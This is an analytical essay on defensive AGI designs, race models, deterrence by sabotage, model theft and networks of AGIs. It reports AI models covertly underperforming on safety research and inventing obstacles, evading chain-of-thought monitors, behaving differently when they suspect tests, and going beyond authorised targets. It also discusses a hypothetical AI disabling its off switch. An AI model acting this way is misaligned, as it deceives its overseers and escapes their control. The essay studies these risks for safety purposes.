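The researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised the most serious objection to the AI Nanny. As Turchin and colleagues summarise it, making a Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. A system that can find hidden laboratories, break into their computers and command robots could use the same skills to disable its own off switch, so its makers could not count on shutting it down and would have to rely on its goals.

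Goertzel rejects as wholly implausible the stronger claim that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AI that keeps its friendly goals. He argues that keeping an AI's goals stable while it radically redesigns itself is very difficult, and a Nanny wouldn't redesign itself. He also argues that power wouldn't corrupt a Nanny, because the saying that power corrupts describes human psychology. But even if a Nanny were easier to build, it could still need most of the same safety work.

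Goertzel also discusses the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems will tend to seek resources and power. He replies that this applies mainly to AIs competing with others of similar strength, and a Nanny would have no equals. This reply is weak because resources and self-protection help with almost any goal, even without competitors. A Nanny would even have instructions to stay more powerful than everyone else.

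Goertzel's optimism also depended on how AGI would be built. He expected designs with explicitly written goals, and he conceded that a Nanny would be harder to make from a brain-like system that its designers poorly understood. The leading models of 2026 are closer to the second kind, because developers shape their behaviour through training and can't read the models' goals in a file.

A more modest design has a better chance. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that carries out a series of limited orders from people, in contrast to a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals by itself. It might be easier to make safe for four reasons:

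- It can ask its users questions before and during a task.
- It needs only enough power for the task, so its makers can limit its abilities.
- Each task ends, after a bounded amount of effort.
- Its makers have to explain one task to it, which may be simpler than explaining everything people value.

*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* adds that an obedient AI could help people keep it aligned as it became smarter. Similarly, Carlsmith's definition in *What is it to solve the alignment problem* would let people solve the problem without giving AI their values, if they could control it and get the work they wanted from it.

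These advantages fit parts of the defensive job better than the whole. An AGI could finish inspecting a data centre, but it would have to keep stopping dangerous projects indefinitely. People would have to break that job into limited orders and keep issuing them, which would give those people lasting power over everyone else. Arbital warns that a task-directed AI could tempt its users for as long as they used it.

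Some limits would also make the system worse at its job. Arbital discusses an AI whose makers forbid it to model human minds in detail. This would make it less able to manipulate people, but also less able to work out where a determined group had hidden a laboratory.

Two commenters on the Arbital article disagree about whether such a design is practical. One argues that involving humans in every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impossible, so an AI should usually predict what its users would say and ask them only occasionally. The other thinks predicting people reliably enough for this is much harder than building a cautious system that avoids side effects and reports any large ones in advance.

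The second commenter thinks there is a more than 50 per cent chance that a sovereign is much harder to build than a task-directed AI, but allows that nearly all the difficulty may lie in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify. If so, a limited system saves little work, and Muehlhauser and Salamon are right.

### What the models of 2026 do

Recent models provide some evidence about that shared difficulty. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. OpenAI staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as research into making AI more capable, and about 10 per cent when OpenAI presented it as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6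 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. It did not find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

Many of a defensive AGI's orders, such as to spy on people or sabotage a laboratory, could raise similar doubts. Its operators could respond if it disagreed and refused openly, but they might conclude that the world was safe if it searched half-heartedly and reported finding nothing.

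Other results are more encouraging. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But a defensive AGI would need to do its work faithfully as well as stay within its limits, and Astra secretly did poor work in another test.

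The operators of a defensive AGI also could not assume that an upgraded version was as trustworthy as the last. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The case also shows that tests can catch a bad model and that a company will sometimes act on the results.

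### What testing would have to show

Before anyone gave such a system power, they would need good evidence that it:

- searches honestly and reports what it finds, including when it has doubts about its orders
- stays within its authority when nobody can check its work
- does not improve itself, build a successor or gather extra resources
- lets people correct it and switch it off, even after it controls robots and surveillance systems
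- contains no secret loyalty to one person, company or government

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards (*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). The full report, *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews. All three activities would be harder with a defensive AGI than with an ordinary product.

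Audits are already less informative because models suspect they are being tested. AISI reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Transformer, an AI news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra also mentions being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, thought this made its tests less useful.

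A model that suspects it is being tested isn't necessarily deceptive, and it may behave just as well when it believes a situation is real. But a good test result can't distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well because it expects a test. More realistic tests might help with ordinary products. For a defensive AGI, however, the most important test is how it behaves once it can overpower everyone, and nobody can stage that convincingly without giving it that power.

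Testing would also require a very large number of trials. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million with that confidence would therefore take about three million tests without a failure. Even at a rate of one in a million, a system that made 1,000 important decisions a day would fail about once every three years. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which would not hold for a model that behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

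Monitoring of deployed models has relied heavily on reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when testers ask them to. OpenAI found that models in GPT-6 Astra's class could evade its monitors when told to try. It saw no sign that they hid reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. These results are stronger evidence that models can evade monitoring than that they tend to. But monitors are needed in case that tendency appears, and OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

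Investigation after an incident works only if people can still collect evidence and change the system. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot, but the operators of a defensive AGI might depend on it for the surveillance records they needed to investigate it. Switching it off would also expose the world to the projects it had been holding back.

Goertzel recommended getting a feel for the system before giving it too much power. Its operators could start at level 1, with a system that only reports suspicious sites to human inspectors, and check its reports against cases they had planted. These tests would show whether the system was competent, and perhaps whether it was honest, while people could still reverse its mistakes. They would show much less about how it would behave at level 4, when people could no longer stop it.

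## Who would build a defensive AGI, and how rivals would respond

A defensive AGI can protect the world only if its makers finish it before someone else finishes a dangerous system and no rival steals or destroys it first. How likely that is depends on who builds it, which could be a company, a single government or a group of governments.

### Three candidate builders

Companies already have the leading models and the people who made them, so a company could start building a defensive AGI without waiting for a law or treaty. But it would have no legal authority to use the AGI against rivals. Breaking into a competitor's computers is a crime in most countries, and a foreign government might treat a break-in at its data centres as an act of war by the company's home state.

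A company is also an easy target for spies. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory staff, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. One researcher described a running joke at work that the company was "the leading Chinese AI lab". Harris and Harris concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory.

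Weak security is one reason some people want the US government to build superintelligence itself. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in secret. A few months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that the free world's "very survival" was at stake in the race with China. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first.

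Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace the case for racing to four assumptions:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- It would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else.
- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- A rival is already racing, or soon will be.

They doubt the second and fourth. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun, and they argued that a country that starts racing makes its rivals more likely to race too. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. The doubt about decisive advantage also counts against a defensive AGI, because a system too weak to dominate other countries would also be too weak to stop their AI projects.

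Another reason to favour one concentrated effort, according to Turchin and colleagues, is that the first project may be the most careful. Scientists on the Manhattan Project checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Later programmes took more risks. The Soviet Union, for example, exploded a bomb over its own troops. But two or three nuclear programmes are weak evidence about AI, and the Manhattan Project had no close competitor to make it hurry.

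Governments could also build the system together. The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mines to reactors. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, with help from stolen American designs.

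Much of the dispute was about which side had to act first. Baruch's plan would have stopped the Soviet project while the United States still had its nuclear monopoly. A joint AGI project would face the same problem if one member were well ahead when the talks began.

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" take their name from the European physics laboratory that twelve countries founded in the 1950s. Turchin and colleagues list an "AI CERN" that would build an AI Nanny. Members would share the costs and have less reason to race one another. But CERN's founding convention rules out military work, and a defensive AGI would need the abilities of a weapon. The convention also requires the laboratory to make its results public, and publishing the AGI's design would help others build a dangerous copy.

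Joint control could also be slow. If five governments each independently approved 90 per cent of the necessary actions, all five would approve only about 59 per cent of them.

### How large a lead the builder would have

The builder needs a large enough lead to test its system carefully and still stop its rivals before they catch up. A project with a six-month lead that needed four months to find and disable its rivals would have only two months for safety work. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a healthy lead partly so that it could slow down at the most dangerous stage.

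Researchers have mostly measured a related gap, between the best closed models and the best models whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The measured gap between open-weight and frontier models depends on the test. In cybersecurity, which is especially relevant to a system that has to break into other laboratories, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. An earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests but four to six on public ones, possibly because developers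 can tune their models to public tests.

These figures are a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China, because leading open models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro are Chinese. They leave out secret government projects and unreleased company models. They also don't show how far the leading company leads its nearest rival.

A lead of a few months could also matter more if AI begins to automate its own development. If progress became ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the old speed. That would help the leader overpower its rivals, but it would help much less with safety, because people would still have only four months to check the system.

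### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects the care that developers take. In it, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

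A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners, so a team can gain a lot by taking risks when µ is small.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. But if one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins about 59.5 per cent of the time and its expected value rises to about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting safety until s = 0.5, where each has an expected value of only 0.25. Neither team gains by moving alone from there, because a safety level of 0.4 would give it 0.238 and 0.6 would give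 it 0.243. The race then ends in disaster half the time, although both teams would have preferred that they both choose complete safety.

In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that number is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

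| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger or leaves it unchanged. More teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

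Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that learns a rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety level for the same lead.

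Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging teams, which favours a joint project over a national one. The percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows µ or e for the real race. The model also assumes that each team chooses its safety level only once and that a losing team cannot attack the winner.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Real rivals could attack. During the Cold War, fear of retaliation kept both sides from striking first, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason why this deterrence fails in a race to AGI. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives, so it strikes first only if the prize is worth at least (1 − π)D/π, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal and D is the damage from retaliation. This leaves aside the cost of the attack itself. If π is 10 per cent, the prize has to be worth at least nine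 times the damage.

In the paper's model of the AGI race, a state that holds back is no safer, because its rival's AI could cause the same catastrophe. The severity of that catastrophe, D, therefore does not affect the state's decision about whether to wait.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restore a reason for restraint in 2025. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence should expect others to wreck its project before it finishes. The threat would work roughly like this:

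1. Each state spies on its rivals' AI projects and makes known what it would not tolerate. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do fully automated AI research.
2. If a rival approaches that point, the state covertly sabotages its training runs.
3. If the rival continues, the state moves to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres.
4. As a last resort, it threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

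To keep such a conflict limited, states would build data centres far from cities, discuss their red lines and let others verify some of what they were doing. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe the aim as delaying destabilising projects for some years, until states can agree on a more stable arrangement.

A more powerful kind of defensive AGI would be an obvious target for attack, since its purpose is to control what everyone else builds. Its makers would have to hide it, protect it from sabotage, or persuade rivals to accept it.

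MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that red lines are hard to draw because progress towards automated research is gradual, so a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. It adds that an attack at the moment of full automation might come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put superintelligence months or years after full automation, and that vague threats can deter. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack.

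Developments in 2026 support MIRI's view on this point. AI already accounts for much of the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic, but people still direct the research, and the change had no clear date. A rival could automate nearly all of its research without triggering a threat that applies only to "fully" automated research.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can notice a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. A state may lose the race by missing such an advance, or start a war by mistaking a new cloud computing service for a superintelligence project. Spying also makes rivals more suspicious, because the information that shows a project's progress can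 help the spy's country catch up.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, better information about rivals makes the race more dangerous, whereas MAIM depends on states having that information. The two aren't strictly in conflict, because states under MAIM watch each other in order to intervene. But if the threat of sabotage isn't believable, states would still be watching each other, and this could make the race more dangerous, as the model predicts.

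Sabotage may only delay a rival's AGI project, since a developer can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years, and that a rival would lose time and money protecting itself even if nobody attacked. Delay may be enough to bring a rival to negotiations, but it is less likely to stop a government that believes its survival depends on winning.

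In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that the victim of sabotage could threaten to retaliate. American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. If both sides know this, the threat of sabotage is a much weaker deterrent.

Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. They think one might if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast, since the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than let the balance of power shift. Such a crisis would be especially dangerous in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

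How rivals respond may depend most on how fast AI improves. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), compares two cases. If more resources bring gradual gains, the weaker state can tolerate being behind and loses by attacking. If they bring sudden and decisive gains, waiting may harm it more than a war would. The second case is a problem for the makers of a defensive AGI, because the more decisive its power, the better it could do its job and the stronger a rival's reason to attack it early.

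Hendrycks and Khoja answer many of these criticisms by saying that the dangers come from racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that a state might attack a threatening project even if no one had proposed MAIM. That makes MAIM more convincing as a warning than as a plan. MIRI would apply deterrence much earlier, to chip factories and large concentrations of chips, which are easier to monitor, but deterrence then starts to resemble the enforcement of a ban.

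### Why a defensive project looks like a bid for dominance

A government that says its AGI will only prevent others from building dangerous systems would still have to give it the same skills as an AGI built for conquest. Both projects would use the same chips, employ the same kinds of researchers and need similar secrecy. They would differ in the orders the system receives, which its owners could change quickly.

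In their report, Harris and Harris want an American project to develop "AI-powered denial capabilities" that would stabilise the world, and to disrupt adversaries' similar projects from the start. An American official could call that defence, but a Chinese official would see it as a plan to sabotage China's AI industry while the United States built superintelligence.

A state that built a defensive AGI to protect itself would make other states less secure, and they would respond in kind. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence was for peaceful use. Even a sincere promise would bind only the current government, and a singleton could last much longer.

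Inspections would help more, because rivals could examine the system's instructions, watch its training and keep staff on site. But the closer they looked, the easier it would be for them to steal the system or learn how to disable it. Shared control would remove much of the reason for suspicion, provided the partners joined before one of them had a decisive lead.

### Critch's objection

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that planning to stop all other projects by force does harm long before anyone has an AGI that could do it. Outsiders who learn that a company has such a plan have reason to fear the company, race against it or interfere with it. Its staff have to accept that they are preparing to impose their will on the rest of the world, which makes it harder for them to trust one another and to work with anyone else.

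Critch also thinks people who argue for such a plan usually skip a step, going from "someone must stop careless developers" to "we must do it ourselves". A company with powerful AI could instead demonstrate the danger and help governments and other institutions act on it. The result might be just as decisive, but many people would have taken part in the decision.

A defender of unilateral action can answer that governments may not act in time. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face supports this, since it led to calls for testing but no halt. If a rival were weeks from releasing an uncontrollable system, waiting for permission could be fatal. But any developer that overestimated its own trustworthiness or a rival's recklessness could make the same argument, and if several companies were capable of acting, the most alarmed one would act first.

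Giving up the intention wouldn't fully reassure rivals either, because they can't observe a company's intentions and would still see that it had enough power to disable their projects. Critch's alternative works best if the company also gives outsiders real control over how it uses its AI.

### Theft of the model

A developer could lose its lead overnight if a rival stole its model. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes five security levels that researchers at RAND, a policy institute, developed for AI models. The highest is meant to withstand the best state espionage groups, which may have 1,000 or more staff and spend years on one operation. These groups can recruit insiders, tamper with hardware before delivery, and learn about a model from a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions.

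A project at that level would keep the weights in guarded buildings, on computers with no outside connection, and would screen its staff intensively. Screening would be difficult because, by one count, nearly half of top AI researchers come from China. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, replies that only the few people who handle the full weights would need such strict conditions.

Nevo sees a harder problem once a system is in use, because nobody has a reliable way to stop attackers from extracting the weights of a model connected to the internet. A defensive AGI would have to connect to the world's networks to search them, often to computers that its enemies control.

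A rival that stole the model would probably be less inclined to attack. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, describes stealing a model as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But the defensive project would lose the lead it needed, and the thieves might remove the model's built-in limits.

### Who would control the project

If the builder keeps its lead, repels the attacks and solves alignment, a few people would command a system that nobody else could resist. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the misuse of an aligned AGI among the catastrophic risks of a race, defined as risks comparable to the deaths of at least 100 million people. Better alignment doesn't reduce this danger, because a more obedient system carries out harmful orders more reliably.

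Supporters of a democratic lead reply that someone will probably have this power, and that elected governments with courts and a free press are less likely to abuse it than an authoritarian state. This is a reasonable argument for preferring that a democracy win, but its institutions might not survive. Courts and voters restrain leaders partly because leaders depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and a government with a defensive AGI might need far fewer of them.

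Harris and Harris accept that existing checks were not designed for superintelligence. They propose safeguards comparable to the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the system unchecked. The American chain of command is a poor model because the president alone can order a launch. Its rules mainly stop junior officers from acting without authority.

A better design would require several independent bodies to approve each use of force, and would let any of them suspend the system. These bodies could include the legislature and the courts in a national project, and rival governments in an international one, since rivals would have the strongest reasons to watch one another. Each additional veto would make abuse less likely, but would also increase the chance that the system was blocked from stopping a dangerous project.

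## How a network of AGIs would restrain a dangerous one

A network of AGIs would consist of many AIs of similar power, with different owners, that would jointly stop any member that became dangerous. This would avoid concentrating power in a single defensive system.

Turchin and colleagues see two sources of safety in a network of AGIs. First, the combined intelligence of many AIs far exceeds that of any single rogue AI, so together they should be able to stop it. Second, AIs with different goals have to bargain, so a mistake in one AI's goals need not decide the future. If one AI rules the world, everything depends on the goals its makers gave it when they created it, as *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) points out.

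Suppose each AI independently has a 10 per cent chance of having seriously mistaken goals. A single ruling AI would then have a 10 per cent chance of being a disaster. Among ten AIs of equal power, the chance that most have mistaken goals is only about 0.015 per cent, but the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. A network is therefore much less likely to fail completely but much more likely to contain a rogue, so variety of goals protects people only if the other AIs can restrain the rogue. The mistakes also have to be independent, which they would not be among ten copies of one model, since the copies would share its flaws.

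### From a warning to containment

Restraining a rogue would take four steps:

1. **Members see one another's activity.** Turchin and colleagues imagine AI projects that freely exchange ideas, data and results, so a project that stopped sharing would attract attention. In 1939 German scientists stopped publishing on uranium, which hinted that they were working on a bomb.
2. **They notice a deviation.** Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper from Google DeepMind, suggest watching for AIs that take an unusual share of computing power, create new agents quickly or suddenly do much better on tests.
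3. **They deny the rogue resources.** Other members refuse to trade with it or sell it hardware, and they secure the computers it might try to take over.
4. **They contain it.** Overseers stop the AI itself, its copies and any work it has delegated to other agents.

All this has to happen before the rogue outgrows the rest. If n AIs start out equal and the rogue's power doubles, relative to each of the others, in every period T, it will match all the others combined after T × log₂(n − 1):

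| AIs in the network | Doublings needed | If power doubles monthly | If power doubles daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 month | 1 day |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3 months | 3 days |
| 100 | 6.6 | 7 months | 7 days |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 13 months | 13 days |

If the network had ten times as many members, a rogue AGI would need only three or four more doublings to match it. Slowing the rogue's growth is more effective, so denying it hardware is very important. In a very fast takeoff, even a large network would have only days to act.

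The calculation treats power as a single quantity, but a rogue AGI might do terrible harm long before it became as powerful as the others. Turchin and colleagues mention an AI that quickly builds a dangerous virus or a very large nuclear bomb. They think a network could probably prevent such acts or limit the damage, but they don't explain how.

### Openness

The founders of OpenAI hoped to create something like this network by spreading AI widely. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). That December they and others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit and wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" (reprinted in Conn 2015, *OpenAI Announced*).

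Elektor reported that Altman thought many AIs would stop the occasional bad one, just as humanity can contain its villains because most people are good. Musk was more worried about who would control AI. In an interview with Altman (2016), *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, he warned that a small group could misuse advanced AI or a dictator could steal it from them.

The comparison with people has a weakness. No villain can make a million copies of himself overnight, whereas an AI with enough chips could.

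Openness also helps projects that don't reciprocate, because a secretive project could read everything the members of an open network published and add its own discoveries. The members could then lose the lead over outsiders that Turchin and colleagues expect them to keep by learning from one another. Bostrom has objected that openness could speed up dangerous research, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, adding teams usually increases the danger.

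OpenAI now keeps its most powerful models closed. It has released two smaller open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, while Anthropic has released none, according to TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*. Most major Chinese developers do publish their weights. SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want American developers to publish theirs too, partly so that they don't lose customers to Chinese rivals. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one on 3 December 2026.

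Altman still makes the original argument. Axios' *Sam Altman on the promise and peril of AI* (2025) quotes him hoping for "way more good AI that can counteract the bad", and Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* reports that he fears a single company gaining control of AI. But OpenAI's *Our principles* allows for periods when the company would trade some "empowerment" for more "resilience".

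Open weights disperse power, but they make a rogue AGI harder to exclude. Nobody can recall a published model, and anyone with suitable chips can remove its safeguards and run it where no other member can see it. Publishing weights also doesn't distribute the chips needed to run them. If two companies owned most of the world's computing power, they could run far more copies of an open model than everyone else combined.

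### Strengthening the defenders

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, thinks dispersing AI is not enough. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc" (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), which means speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without giving more power to a central authority. His follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), argues that many independent groups can coexist where defence is easy, but that where attack is easy, the likely result is a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest.

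Buterin divides defence into physical, biological, cyber and information defence. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends within two months. Air filters already slow the virus, portable testers detect it in a single breath, and about 60 per cent of people follow simple advice about masks and staying home. Such defences would work just as well against a virus designed by a rogue AI, and nobody would have to identify the AI first.

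Critics told Buterin that AGI might be only about three years away and superintelligence another three years after that, which would leave too little time to build all this. He replied with two further measures. Courts could hold people liable for harm done by AI, including the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give owners a reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, governments could prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. Each approval would cover every chip, so the bodies couldn't favour one user over another. But any one of them could halt AI everywhere by refusing to sign, which would also switch off most of the AIs meant to contain a rogue one.

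Developers can also help defenders by giving them new models first. Anthropic released the same model in two versions on 9 November 2026, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. A security team could use it to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had an equally capable tool.

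This head start is short, since AISI found that open-weight models were only months behind in cybersecurity, and many organisations are slow to install patches. The arrangement also depends on Fable's safeguards, because an attacker who bypassed them would have the same underlying model as the defenders.

In Buterin's terms, restricted release is defensive but not decentralised, because Anthropic decides who counts as a defender. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in June that the then-current Mythos model could endanger banks and infrastructure. Altman objected that people who fear such risks are too willing to give up liberty for safety. But publishing the unrestricted model immediately would have given it to attackers on the same day as defenders.

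### Services instead of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a network made mostly of tools. In this model, called Comprehensive AI Services, superintelligence consists of many services, each doing a limited task with limited resources in limited time. A translation service, for example, could draw on more knowledge of history and chemistry than any person has and still only translate. Other services would develop new ones, so AI could improve rapidly without any one system rewriting itself. Together, the services could do anything an AGI could.

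A dangerous agent that appeared in a prepared world would meet defences as advanced as itself. In Drexler's terms, a superintelligent agent there would have "supercapabilities", which are enormous by today's standards, but not "superpowers", which an AI has only if it far exceeds everyone else.

Preparation would start with AI services competing to design attacks and defences in simulations biased in the attackers' favour. Societies would then install the successful defences with a wide margin of safety, monitor what untrusted groups could physically do, and block threats as they appeared. Nobody would need to align the dangerous agent, because the defences would limit its physical power whatever its goals. Some parts of such a defence exist, and Drexler gives the example of operating systems with certain mathematically provable security properties.

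Drexler admits that AI services could also help people build dangerous agents, and that linked services might start to behave like an agent nobody intended. He also expects that fast progress with private tools could put one developer far ahead, leaving one member to dominate the network.

The industry has not developed quite as Drexler described. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises his report for neglecting foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler's update, applies the idea of services to systems built from such models. But if thousands of services use the same few models, they may share flaws, and a few companies can change or withdraw all of them. Many of today's models also work as agents on long, open-ended projects, and Drexler hoped services would make such agents unnecessary.

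### A multipolar singleton

Turchin and colleagues describe a network of AI agents with their own goals. They call it a "multipolar singleton" because its members would negotiate and trade until they acted together as one authority. Each AI would have to gain more from cooperation than from conflict, and the network would need a peaceful way to settle disputes and a shared police force against rogue AIs. Expanding into space might reduce conflict, since AIs with very ambitious goals could go in different directions.

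The number of members would affect how the network behaved. Two AIs might face each other as the superpowers did in the Cold War. A few dozen would resemble today's countries, and thousands or billions would resemble a population of people. The members of a small network could agree more easily, but losing one would weaken the network more.

Such a network requires several AIs to reach a high level at about the same time. Turchin and colleagues thought in 2019 that there were already enough AI teams for this to happen. They also suggested that someone could sell cheap, safe "robotic brains" that don't improve themselves, so that most customers would have no reason to build anything more dangerous.

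The design protects people less than the others do. The AIs would bargain among themselves, and humans would do well only if enough of the powerful members cared about them. Turchin and colleagues accept that some members might have goals that harm people.

### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues worry instead that the network itself could become the dangerous AGI, which they call a "patchwork AGI". For instance, one agent might produce a financial report by asking a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them, though none could do the whole job alone. If enough agents combined their skills this way, the group might reach general intelligence without anyone noticing, and testing each agent separately would not reveal it.

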